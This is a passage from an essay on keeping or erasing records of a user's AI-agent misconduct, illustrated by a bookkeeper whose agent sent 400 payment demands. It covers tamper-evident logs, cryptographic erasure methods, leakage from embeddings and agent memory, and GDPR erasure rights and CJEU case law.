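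Even writers who defend forgetting after a civil war attach conditions that protect victims. In *Political Forgetting*, Bryan (2026) would allow a community to stop paying attention to old divisions only if they no longer unjustly disadvantage any group, all the relevant groups agree, and people can bring the matter back if they need to. *…And if there was also a duty to forget*, an opinion note in the Red Cross's journal, accepts that forgetting is sometimes the only safe choice but recommends remembering where possible. Both works concern whole societies rather than personnel files, but a provider that deletes an entry at the bookkeeper's request, without consulting anyone she harmed, would fail two of Bryan's conditions: that the relevant groups agree and that people can bring the matter back.

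**History.** De Baets points out that the historical importance of records often becomes clear only long after they were created, when a deletion rule may already have removed them. He recounts a French case in which a wartime collaborator sued the historian Michèle Cotta over her 1964 book, which reported that he had been sentenced to death and executed. He had in fact been pardoned. A Paris court cleared Cotta, partly because she had done all she could to correct the mistake, and held that an amnesty could not erase events that had happened.

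De Baets does not conclude that every name should stay public. He draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1975 that the "reformed sinner" should be left alone once a case was no longer news, because the truth about that person may have little value to anyone else. Historians who study patterns, including future historians of AI agents, can usually work with anonymised cases.

**Rewriting the past.** De Baets quotes the legal scholar Cécile de Terwangne, who asks whether people should have a right "to rewrite their past, and consequently that of others". In version A, if the bookkeeper removes her entry while the customers' complaints stay online, the firm looks like the culprit, and the company that built the agent may too. Erasing a wrongdoer's record can thus shift suspicion onto the innocent. It is safer to remove only her name and keep the explanation of how the emails came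 to be sent.

Companies have long been freer than people to escape their past records. Blanchette and Johnson cite Oscar Gandy's observation that a corporation can dissolve and re-form under a new name whenever its directors choose. They ask why individuals shouldn't have a similar option, though a victim could just as reasonably question whether companies should have it.

**Deterrence.** If misconduct disappears from view after three years, the consequences for the wrongdoer are lighter than if it stays visible for life, and some people will take less care. How much less depends on what they know and how far ahead they look. A bookkeeper in a hurry probably isn't considering whether a record lasts three years or ten, whereas a fraudster planning to return under a new name might be. Deterrence therefore supports long records more clearly for deliberate, repeated abuse than for a single lapse.

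**Changing the audience.** Perhaps the records should stay and people should learn to read them more kindly. Garcia-Murillo and MacInnes (2018), in *Così fan tutte*, prefer this kind of society-wide change, with more openness and stronger laws against discrimination, to individual erasure. One of Schneier's readers likewise argued that speakers should relearn how to apologise, and that listeners should accept that people say foolish things and change their minds. *Enlightened remembering and the paradox of forgetting* describes deliberately choosing to see the past more constructively as itself a form of forgetting.

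There is strong evidence against this idea. In two survey experiments and two experiments with real incentives, Brandimarte, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2018) found that participants heavily discounted generous or moral behaviour from the distant past. Participants hardly discounted greedy or immoral behaviour, however old it was, because they saw it as more revealing of character. So a client could come to give little weight to the bookkeeper's later years of careful work and still judge the bookkeeper by the 400 emails. The experiments cannot show what people would do after growing up with everyone's mistakes on display, but they give little reason to expect more tolerance.

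Lundgren, in *An unrealistic and undesirable alternative to the right to be forgotten*, doubts that the change would happen. He also argues that it would not be enough, because people share an interest in living partly out of view even when nobody discriminates against them. Basu likewise argues that close relationships depend on being able to show some things only to some people. The bookkeeper would be helped by kinder readers in version A, but in version B she needs readers who are better informed.

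### Deleting the record or restricting who sees it

Basu distinguishes three kinds of forgetting, which apply fairly well to files. *No-trace forgetting* destroys the information. *Siloing* keeps it but excludes it from decisions it should not affect. *Archival forgetting* leaves it where people could find it with effort, like a notice in an old local newspaper that exists only in print.

The fresh-start argument mostly supports restricting who can see the records, since it concerns access by future clients, not by the provider's safety engineers. American credit law similarly limited what bureaus could report, with exceptions when more money was at stake. A 1975 industry manual gave the thresholds as $50,000 for a loan or life insurance policy and an annual salary of $20,000 for a job.

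Restricting access to a record can still reveal what it contains, however. The credit bureau Equifax added a sentence to some reports saying that the law prevented it from passing on older information from a former employer. It did so only when it believed the information was unfavourable, so a careful reader could infer that something bad was being withheld. An administrative law judge found that this broke the law. Juvenile records are also hard to contain because schools, social services and other agencies may each hold a copy under their own rules, as Basu explains. A school may already have expelled the child by the time a court clears the file.

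A better reason to delete records is that some people stay silent for fear that the provider, or a court that can compel it, might read their words. A rule that bars employers from seeing the records doesn't address that fear. The 2025 order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations applied to data OpenAI still held, and could not have recovered data it had already destroyed. This supports promptly deleting ordinary chats that nobody has flagged or complained about.

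The arguments from victims and history rarely require open access. Blanchette describes an archive of files from a bankrupt Silicon Valley law firm, with several million records on thousands of internet start-ups. Client confidentiality may keep most of it closed to historians indefinitely, but its rules are meant to let researchers answer general questions without exposing any client. A similar archive of agent failures could serve safety research without exposing the bookkeeper. For version A, I expect that restricting access for some years and then removing her name would satisfy most of the arguments on both sides.

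 In version B, by contrast, correction comes first, and afterwards she can fairly ask for the whole episode to go.

### Claims that evidence could settle

No experiment will settle whether forgiving requires remembering, because that is a question about what forgiveness is, but much of the rest of the dispute depends on facts.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Lasting records make people hold back lawful speech | Compare what users ask a chatbot when they believe it keeps chats for 30 days and when they believe it keeps them for years |
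| A fresh start improves later conduct and employment | Follow similar people whose records did and did not become sealed |
| Hiding a record moves the cost to employers, lenders or innocent applicants | Track hiring, lending and losses before and after the change |
| Shorter records weaken deterrence | Compare rates of misconduct before and after a change in retention periods |
| Reminders make forgiveness harder | Show some victims the old record again, and measure resentment in both groups |
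| People grow more tolerant as more pasts become visible | Repeat the experiments of Brandimarte and colleagues over many years |

Researchers have studied the claims about fresh starts and shifted costs most directly, using criminal and credit records. *Right to be Delisted* (2025), a survey experiment that Google published, measured public opinion on removing public-interest information from search results. Respondents generally viewed search engines more favourably when they left the information accessible. Google has a stake in that result, and the findings may not apply to a record of how a freelance bookkeeper behaved on one bad afternoon, which may not be of public interest.

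## Making a log tamper-evident and still erasing personal data from it

A tamper-evident log is designed to expose any edit to an old entry, even one that only removes the bookkeeper's name and keeps the account of how the emails went out. Engineers can erase personal data and keep the log tamper-evident if they decide, before writing the first entry, which parts of it they may later have to remove.

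### Building the log

A hash function, written H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice for logs, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one letter of the input produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A *hash chain* uses this to tie each record to all the earlier ones. If r_i is record number i, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, the log stores this hash next to the record:

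`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)`

Suppose the bookkeeper's instruction is record 500, and someone later changes "summarise the overdue accounts" to "chase the overdue accounts". Hash 500 no longer matches the record. If the forger corrects hash 500, hash 501 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log.

A forger who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes in moments, leaving a consistent chain. The chain therefore protects only people who kept a hash from before the change.

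A *Merkle tree* makes it quick to check a single entry. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, is left. To prove that a log of 2^20 entries (about a million) includes a particular email, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels. The verifier hashes the entry, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. If the final result equals the root, the entry was in the log. Twenty hashes of 32 bytes make a proof of 640 bytes, and doubling the size of the log adds only 32 bytes. One of the 400 customers could check the entry about their own email this way without seeing the other 399 customers' entries.

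*Anchoring* makes tampering detectable even when the forger controls the whole log. The operator regularly deposits the latest hash or root somewhere the operator cannot change it, such as a timestamping service or a public blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules). If someone then rewrites the log, it will no longer match the deposited value.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final event, which had no later entry to check it against. Sealing each batch of 100 events in a Merkle tree exposed tampering there too. But neither layer caught an operator who kept two versions of the log and showed them to different people, because each version was internally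 consistent. Anchoring exposed this at all ten positions.

Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They based this on the usage they measured and the network fees they assumed. Larger batches cost less but give a dishonest operator more time to rewrite events before they are anchored. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves 100 seconds, and a batch of 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes.

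Many logs don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that storage that prevents overwriting is enough for a company's internal audits, and that two parties who already trust the same timestamping service may do better using it. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, plans to use "qualified" timestamps, which EU law presumes to be accurate. The case for a public chain is strongest when the parties never agreed on a neutral witness, as would be true of the bookkeeper, the firm and the provider.

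### What the proofs leave open

A Merkle proof shows that an entry was in the log when the operator computed the root, but not that the entry is true. The false entry in version B would have an equally valid proof.

A tamper-evident log also doesn't show that the operator recorded everything. If an action bypasses the recording software, it never gets a hash, so checking the hashes won't reveal the omission. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their design can detect a missing batch, but not an event left out of a batch before it was sealed. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which program it is executing, but they haven't built this.

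*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a related gap in searching. A log operator could return only ten of twenty matching entries, and every proof it supplied would still be valid. Figuera's protocol, Sello, takes a different approach to omission. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. An email provider would thus vouch for the 400 messages independently of the agent's software.

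The protocol would help against an agent company that falsified its log, but it would help less in version B, where the email provider saw a valid login and 400 messages but never saw the invoice. The protocol also can't reveal actions that involve no participating service, and according to Figuera, no services use it as of 2026.

### Five ways to erase one entry

Suppose the entry about the bookkeeper contains her ten-digit phone number, her instruction, the time and the list of recipients. Suppose also that she has a legal right to have her data erased. If the provider deletes the entry, the chain breaks, and an auditor cannot tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up.

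The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, assessed several ways around this in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines concern blockchains, but the same cryptography works in a company's own log.

The simplest method is to keep personal data out of the chain. The chain holds a random reference number, an ordinary database holds the entry, and erasure means deleting the database row. This works well for the person whose data is erased, but it has a serious weakness for the auditor even before erasure, because the provider could have changed the row at any time without changing the chain. Designers therefore usually put a value in the chain that depends on the entry's content.

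That could be the encrypted content itself. If the provider encrypts everything about the bookkeeper with a key used only for her entries, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including copies in backups that are hard to edit. This method, called crypto-erasure, depends on nobody having copied the key and on the cipher staying secure for as long as the encrypted text exists. The EDPB warns that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually fail if a chain lasts indefinitely.

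If the provider stores a plain hash of a person's phone number, an attacker can still recover the number, even though nobody can run a hash function backwards. There are only 10^10 ten-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates 10^9 hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds and see which result matches.

Mixing a random value, called a salt, into the hash helps only if the salt is long and secret. If the salt is stored beside the hash, the search takes ten seconds again. A secret value of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and trying them all at the same speed would take around 10^22 years. A *keyed hash* uses a secret like this as its key. While the key exists, the provider can recompute the hash and confirm that the entry concerns her. Once the provider has destroyed the key, even someone who knows her number can't check whether the entry is hers.

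The provider needs a separate key for each person or entry. With one key for everybody, the same phone number would always give the same hash. That would help the provider recognise a banned user who returns, but it would also link the bookkeeper's entries to each other, and the provider couldn't destroy the key for her alone.

A *hiding commitment* works like a sealed envelope: the provider fixes a value now and can reveal it later, but the outside gives nothing away. In a standard scheme, the commitment to a number m is

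`C = g^m × h^r`

Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group where raising to a power is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and r is a random secret. To open the commitment, the provider reveals m and r, and the auditor recomputes C. For every other number m' there is some r' that gives the same C, so once the provider has deleted m and r, nobody can determine from C whose phone number it held, even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call such a scheme *perfectly hiding*. The EDPB considers a leftover commitment of this type useless for recovering or recognising the data.

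With that protection, the auditor's evidence depends on nobody knowing the number x for which h = g^x. Anyone who found x could open the same commitment to a different phone number by choosing r' = r + (m − m')/x, calculated modulo the size of the group. Today's computers cannot find x in a well-chosen group, but a large quantum computer could. Future advances in code-breaking would therefore undermine the auditor's evidence if the log used perfectly hiding commitments, whereas they would expose the person if the log were encrypted.

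A *redactable chain* replaces the ordinary hash with a formula like this one and deliberately gives someone the key, x. The key-holder can then replace the bookkeeper's entry with a blank one and adjust r so that the hash stays the same and all later links still match. The key-holder could also falsify the entry, for example by changing "summarise" to "chase". Splitting the key among several organisations and logging every redaction would reduce this danger, but an auditor would then have to trust those organisations as well as the mathematics.

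| Method | What remains after erasure | Who could still link it to her | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data outside the chain, reference number inside | A number that leads nowhere | Anyone with an old copy of the database | The content; there was never proof that it was unaltered |
| Encryption under her own key | The whole entry, unreadable | Anyone who kept the key, or who can break the cipher later | The content of every entry under that key |
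| Keyed hash | 32 random-looking bytes | Anyone who kept the key and can guess the data | The ability to check whether a given text or person matches |
| Hiding commitment | A value that fits every possible phone number | Nobody from the value alone; anyone who kept the data | The ability to check a disclosed value |
| Redactable chain | Whatever the key-holder put there | Anyone who kept the old version | Assurance that the key-holder changed nothing else |

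With any of these methods, the surrounding details can still identify her. If the chain records that an agent sent 400 emails at 14:02 on a certain day, the firm will know whose agent it was. The EDPB's test is whether anyone could still identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", so the time and the number of emails may have to be erased too.

The entry also concerns more than one person. If the provider encrypts all of it under the bookkeeper's key, destroying that key makes the customers' evidence unreadable too, and the provider can't erase one customer's address without erasing the rest. Giving each recipient's address its own key solves this but leaves the provider with 401 keys to manage for one afternoon's work.

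### The regulators' position

The EDPB adopted its final guidelines on blockchain on 7 July 2026, after consulting on a draft from April 2025. Under the guidelines, the "technical impossibility" of erasing data from a blockchain does not excuse a company from data protection law, because the company chose the technology. If it never planned for deletion, it may have to delete the entire chain to comply.

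Encrypted personal data are still personal data, so encrypting an entry doesn't free a company from its other duties. The company may keep personal data for the life of the chain only if it can show that its purpose requires this and that the period is proportionate. Otherwise it should write personal data to the chain only in a form that lets it prevent identification later.

Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company can respond to an erasure request by anonymising the data instead of physically deleting it. The company deletes any data held outside the chain that could identify the person, and what stays in the chain must not identify anyone by itself. The remaining transaction then has no meaning of its own and serves only to keep the rest of the chain verifiable. The EDPB admits that this is hard to achieve in practice, and recommends other tools where a company doesn't need the strong integrity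 a chain provides.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. One passage recommends keeping keyed hashes on the chain as a form of proof, while a later one advises against recording personal data there, whether in plain text, encrypted or hashed. On a cautious reading, a cryptographic commitment is safest, a keyed hash needs careful justification, and a plain hash of guessable data is a mistake.

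Part of the EDPB's guidance does not cover chains that one organisation runs for itself, which is how most providers run their logs. Such an organisation must still assess whether it needs a chain when personal data are involved, and the EDPB suggests the same protective measures could be useful. A company that controls every copy of its log also has less excuse for not deleting data than thousands of strangers running a public network.

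Anchoring a log on a public blockchain can also expose personal data. Agent Flight Recorder puts only a 32-byte root and a link to the previous root on the chain, but the blockchain also records the time and the address of the account that sent them. The EDPB treats such addresses as personal data when someone can link them to a person. If a freelance bookkeeper's agent had its own address, a permanent public record would show when she worked. A provider can avoid this by anchoring thousands of customers' logs together under its own address.

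The consultation drew many objections, which the EDPB summarised in a separate report. Some respondents argued that wallet addresses and public keys are not personal data. Others argued that immutability should take precedence over the GDPR, or that a network with no central operator should be exempt. Some complained that the guidelines favoured "permissioned" chains, where an authority decides who may take part, and that they would ban Bitcoin. Some also saw a conflict between the guidelines and money-laundering law, which requires firms to identify customers and keep records for at least five years.

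The Board made few changes. It clarified terms, cited newer privacy techniques, and noted that money-laundering rules may set the retention period, after which deletion is possible unless another law forbids it. It said that most of the criticism came from misunderstandings of the GDPR or concerned matters outside its remit. It still preferred permissioned blockchains because responsibility is easier to assign in them. It declined to declare any cryptographic method fully compliant, so a designer who follows the guidelines closely still has no guarantee of compliance.

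The objections have merit in one respect. If nobody can instruct all the computers in a public network, it is unclear who is supposed to carry out an erasure. The guidelines encourage the operators to form a legal entity that could take responsibility, but they don't explain what happens if the operators refuse. This is a real difficulty for Bitcoin, but it hardly affects an AI company, which knows who runs its log.

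### Agent logs designed in 2026

Agent Flight Recorder keeps personal content out of the chain. It puts each event's details, from the proposed action to its effects, in separate encrypted storage. The chain holds a hash of those details and basic facts such as the tool's name and the time. In tests on artificial workloads, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Delays at the end of a batch, when the software prepared and signed an anchor, reached about 30 milliseconds. Only 38 events came from real agent runs, all of them coding tasks. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare their system with one that used ordinary timestamps.

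In this design, the software derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. Deleting only the bookkeeper's event key leaves the details recoverable, because anyone with the batch key can calculate the event key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or re-encrypt the batch key. But by their own formula, the master secret can regenerate the batch key, so the details are still recoverable if the operator keeps that secret. The hash of the unencrypted details also survives, so anyone who still has a copy of the details can confirm that it matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues present the method as a practical mechanism and don't claim that it satisfies the GDPR.

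*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks every tool call against a policy and adds each decision to a hash chain. When a retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted details from old rows, marks those rows as redacted, and records the redaction as a new entry. The chain still verifies because it covers fingerprints of the content rather than the encrypted text. An auditor can see that a redaction took place and that the decision itself is unchanged.

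Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the procedure clears the encrypted text and leaves the gateway's master key in place, so the key could still decrypt a backup from the previous week. The fingerprints are plain SHA-256 hashes, so someone could guess a short instruction such as "chase everything overdue" and confirm it by comparing hashes. The gateway added at most 0.03 milliseconds to each decision and passed its tests of edits, deletions and erasure. Those tests check that the software follows its design, not whether an attacker with the backups could recover anything.

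The paper acknowledges two other limits. A rewrite of the entire database will go unnoticed unless the operator has anchored the latest hash elsewhere. Because the gateway holds the secret keys that users sign with, it could forge their signatures, so its records prove little to an outsider who distrusts the operator.

The gateway ties each tool call to the user's most recent signed message, so in version B its log would attribute all 400 emails to the bookkeeper. A cap on emails per hour might have stopped most of them.

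Mandato uses a signed document to state which tools a user allows an agent to use, within what limits, and which actions need a person's confirmation. A proxy between the agent and its tools enforces the document and logs each decision in a hash chain. The log contains sensitive values only as hash commitments, which protect a phone number only if each commitment includes a long secret random value. Racioppi reports targets but no measurements. One target is to find a log record for every tool call, even after deliberately induced crashes. He concedes that an operator could suppress entries before the next timestamp, and proposes shorter intervals between timestamps or a second signatory.

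The measurements suggest that the amount of content is a bigger obstacle to logs like these than speed. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) estimates that a minimal decision record takes 200 to 500 bytes and a full one 5 to 20 kilobytes, and proposes keeping full records only for high-stakes or unusual decisions. This would also leave less personal data to erase later.

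### Copies that deletion misses

Agents usually store what a user said in other places besides the log. Many convert text into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and keep them in a database that can find similar passages quickly. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 records into each of three such databases and tried to delete 500 from each. In ChromaDB, ordinary searches no longer returned the deleted records, but all 500 embeddings were still in the files. The index they tested in FAISS has no delete function. Weaviate's files grew after the deletion, which suggests that it also kept the data, though its format prevented direct extraction.

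They then used an existing program to turn embeddings back into text. It recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places from 98 deleted Wikipedia biographies. Some of these could have been lucky guesses based on similar records, so they also tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the live data, and recovered details from nine. The program recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which, unlike the biographies, were full of doctors' shorthand. The files outlive deletion, but how much an attacker can read from them depends heavily on the kind of text.

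When Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the embeddings and discarded the key, recovery fell to zero. They also found a flaw in this remedy. SQLite, a very common database program, normally marks a deleted row as free space without overwriting it, so a discarded key may still be on the disk. Kodathala's gateway uses SQLite by default, although its master key would open old backups whether or not deleted keys were overwritten.

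Even if a key is completely destroyed, only the data encrypted with it becomes unreadable. Agents write summaries of their conversations, then summarize those summaries. If the bookkeeper's agent had noted that she "ordered payment demands to 400 customers", erasing the original log entry would leave that note in place, even in version B, where it is false.

In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured how often this happens. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write an agent's memory from them. Then they deleted the messages containing the secrets and assumed an attacker had every file and all current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets or their subjects. Encrypting each item separately and destroying the keys of the deleted messages only reduced this to 67, because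 the model had copied the secrets into other memories. Keys shared by a batch of items, the remedy from *Ghost Vectors*, did no better.

The attacker recovered none from Linera, the paper's own system. Linera calculates each memory's key from the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote that memory, so erasing one message makes all its descendants unreadable without anyone having to find them. The master key is structured so that the software can remove its ability to produce one particular key while keeping the others. Agent Flight Recorder's hierarchy doesn't allow this.

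One drawback is that harmless memories are deleted too. If a fraction p of all messages is erased at random, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. With 1% of messages erased, a memory based on four messages has about a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 has about a 37% chance. In the experiment, erasing 1% of messages deleted 73% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Working from four messages at a time also gave better answers, and rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages restored quality in both set-ups.

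Ameur and colleagues used fairly small models, and larger ones may copy secrets more or less often. Their method doesn't remove what a model learned in training or a fact the user repeated in another message, and it leaves visible which memories came from which. But they found similar leaks in mem0, a widely available memory program. Its delete function removed the memories they specified but wrote the old text to a history file.

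Regulators have seen simpler versions of these failures. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) examined 205 decisions on erasure from the GDPR's first five years. In three of them, companies blamed the structure of their databases. The Danish firm Taxa, for example, said it couldn't delete customers' phone numbers because its records depended on them. The regulators rejected the excuse each time and ordered the companies to redesign their systems. Another 15 decisions involved software that handled deletion badly, and five involved erasure requests that weren't applied to every copy of the data.

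These numbers are small, and most of the 205 decisions concerned unanswered requests or misread exemptions. Sun and colleagues point out that such failures are easier to catch. A person can tell when a company ignores a request, but not when a copy survives in its backups.

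## How erasure law treats records of misconduct

A provider doesn't always have to erase the bookkeeper's data from its log, even if it can. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure on six grounds and lets organisations refuse under five exceptions. In version A, where she was reckless and the record is accurate, whether she can have a record erased depends on which record it is, how much time has passed and whether anyone could still sue.

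### The grounds for a request

The bookkeeper sends her request to the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller is normally the provider for a safety flag or a ban, but it is the firm for the complaints folder, so she may have to write to both.

She needs only one of the six grounds, which the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) sets out. They fit her two records differently.

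| Ground | Her entry in the accountability log | Her enforcement record |
|---|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for the original purpose | Strong once the customers have their money back and nobody can still sue | Weak while the ban lasts, because the record exists to enforce it |
| She withdraws her consent, and the controller has no other legal basis | Little use, since companies seldom rely on consent for security logs | Little use, for the same reason |
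| She objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue | Useful | Probably her best ground |
| The controller has processed the data unlawfully | Available if the controller has kept the entry longer than it can justify | Available on the same condition, which a record with no end date may well meet |
| EU or national law requires erasure | Available only if a specific law does so | Available only if a specific law does so |
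| An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | Not available to an adult user | Not available to an adult user |

A person's age at the time can also support an erasure request. Finland's regulator found that a person could have old messages removed from an internet forum because they were a minor when they posted the messages. A teenager who once triggered a chatbot's safety filter would have a better case for erasure than the bookkeeper.

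Objecting helps the bookkeeper because it puts the burden of proof on the provider. Companies often process data on the basis of "legitimate interests", meaning that they or someone else has a good reason to use the data and the person's own interests don't outweigh it. She can object for reasons related to her situation. The provider must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed in *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023) that a controller who cannot prove this must erase the data. She doesn't have to prove that she has reformed, though five years of careful work would make the provider's case harder to prove.

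The provider has one month to act on the request or refuse it. It can take up to two more months if it tells her about the delay. If it refuses, it must tell her why and that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. While it decides, it can restrict the data, which means storing them without otherwise using them.

### Where the exceptions run out

The five exceptions cover freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Each applies only "to the extent that processing is necessary", so a controller may have to delete part of an entry and keep the rest.

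The public health exception does not apply to a record of 400 false invoices. The research exception applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and a developer can study the agent without the bookkeeper's name. The freedom of expression exception applies mainly to newspapers and public databases.

A controller can refuse erasure because of a legal obligation only if EU or national law requires it to keep these data, which the AI Act is unlikely to do for payment reminders. Tax law may require the firm to keep its accounts, including the refunds, but that wouldn't justify keeping the bookkeeper's prompt. In a simpler case, Malta's regulator ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy, because it found no law that required the insurer to keep them.

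The exception for legal claims protects the log much better. Customers who paid can sue the firm, the firm can sue the bookkeeper, and the log is the main evidence in either case. This protection weakens as people get refunds, settle, or run out of time to sue. Article 17 sets no fixed period, and the time limits for lawsuits differ between countries. The mere possibility of a future lawsuit is a poor reason to call the data necessary, because a provider could always imagine one.

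The exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims don't protect an enforcement record for long. An ordinary chatbot provider probably has no general legal duty to keep a record of whom it has banned, and any dispute over a ban will eventually become too old to litigate. After that, the provider has to show that its interest in keeping the user out still outweighs her interest in erasure. It could do so for many years if she had used agents for repeated fraud, but it would struggle if she had been reckless for one afternoon, all the money had been refunded and she had kept a clean record for a long time since. Erasing the record would in practice also end the ban, so a provider that refuses is also claiming that she is still a risk, and it should be able to explain why.

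### Search results and the company register

European courts have ruled on several records that damage people's reputations, but they have not yet decided a case about a banned AI user.

The modern right to be forgotten began with Google Spain in 2014. A search for Mario Costeja González's name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to recover social security debts. The CJEU ruled that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name if the information is no longer relevant, even when the newspaper published it lawfully. The notices themselves could stay on the newspaper's website, so the ruling let people make old information harder to find without requiring anyone to destroy it.

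Salvatore Manni was a director of a company building a tourist complex in Italy. He believed its properties weren't selling because the public company register showed that he had run another company, which went bankrupt in 1992. In 2007 he sued the local chamber of commerce, which kept the register. The chamber appealed after a court in Lecce ordered it to anonymise the entry and compensate him.

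The CJEU sided with the register and gave its reasons in *The Court considers that there is no right to be forgotten* (2017). A limited liability company offers its creditors only its own assets, so people who deal with it need to know who runs it. Disputes can arise long after a company has closed, and countries set different time limits for lawsuits, so the judges could not identify one date after which nobody would need the information. The register also contained only a few facts about each person, and Manni had chosen to do business through a company.

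The CJEU did say that, in exceptional cases and after a sufficiently long time, a country may let people ask for access to an entry to be limited to those with a specific interest in it. Unsold properties did not qualify as an exceptional case, because buyers had a legitimate interest in knowing about the earlier bankruptcy. According to *Manni v. Camera di Commercio Lecce*, an entry in CYRILLA's database of digital rights cases, Italy's Supreme Court then held that Italian law gave no right to be forgotten in the company register.

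A provider could cite *Manni* to justify keeping evidence while claims remain possible, but the comparison is weak for a record of an account ban. Company directors accept publicity in exchange for limited liability, whereas someone who opens a chatbot account gets no such privilege and wouldn't expect to appear in a public register.

### Discharged debts and police files

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, copies information from public registers and supplies it to lenders. Two people, whom the judgment calls UF and AB, had gone through insolvency, and courts had released them from their remaining debts. This information stayed on the public insolvency register for six months, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years. When the two asked SCHUFA to delete the entries, it said the six-month limit didn't apply to it. It was following an industry code of conduct that the regulator had approved.

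The CJEU accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing whether people are likely to repay, and that good information reduces fraud. But a discharge from debt is meant to let people take part in economic life again, and lenders treat it as a bad sign. Private agencies would defeat its purpose if they kept supplying the information after the state had removed it. German lawmakers had already decided that the debtor's interests should prevail after six months, so a private agency couldn't keep the data longer, even if an industry code allowed it.

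Even during the first six months, SCHUFA's copy was not automatically lawful. The judges left the German court to decide whether the agency needed its own copy while anyone could consult the public one.

The same reasoning should apply to a private company that copies a public list of sanctions. If a professional body suspended the bookkeeper and removed the notice when her suspension ended, a background-check company would find it hard to justify keeping a copy for its clients. The ruling's implications for a provider's own list of bans are less clear, because there is no public register with an official retention period to compare it with.

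A Bulgarian man received a one-year suspended sentence for failing to tell the truth as a witness. He served it and was later legally rehabilitated, but the police kept his fingerprints, photograph and DNA sample. Under Bulgarian law, the police could keep these records until he died, and rehabilitation was not a ground for removing them.

According to the CJEU's *Right to erasure* (2024), the judges accepted that police data on convicted people can help solve later crimes, but objected to keeping it for the same period for everyone convicted of an intentional offence. The risk of reoffending depends on, among other things, how serious the offence was and whether the person has offended since. Keeping the data until death is lawful only where specific circumstances justify it. National law must require the police to review regularly whether they still need the data, and must let people have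 it erased when it is no longer needed.

*CJEU Case C‑118/22 / Judgment*, a summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), shows that the case concerned the EU's directive on police data, not the GDPR. The judgment doesn't bind AI providers directly, and a ban record is less intimate than a DNA sample. But a private company would find it awkward to argue that it may keep records of every banned user for life when the police may not do so for every convicted offender. Under the GDPR's preamble, controllers should also set time limits for erasure or regular review. A policy that gives no period for banned accounts, such as OpenAI's European one, is hard to reconcile with that.

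### The names of banned athletes

The closest precedent for a public list of bans comes from sport. Austria's anti-doping law requires the national agency, NADA Austria, to publish the names of banned athletes on its website, with their sport, the violation, and the dates of the ban. The separate legal committee that decides the cases publishes the same details, plus the name of the substance, in press releases. The law allows exceptions for recreational athletes, particularly vulnerable people, and those who helped to uncover other violations.

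Four athletes had received bans, some for a fixed period and some for life. In October 2021 they asked both bodies to remove their names and sports from the websites. The bodies refused, and Austria's data protection authority rejected the athletes' complaints. It told three that they had no right to erasure because the law required publication. It told the fourth, who was facing a four-year ban, that she had no grounds for complaint because nobody had published her name yet.

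In *Case C-474/24*, the CJEU ruled on 14 July 2026 that a notice of an athlete's doping violation doesn't usually count as health data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The notice can count as health data if it names the substance and a reader could combine that with other information to infer something about the athlete's health.

The notices also fell outside the GDPR's special rules on criminal offences. Doping rules apply only to athletes and exist partly to protect the integrity and reputation of their sport, much like a profession's disciplinary rules.

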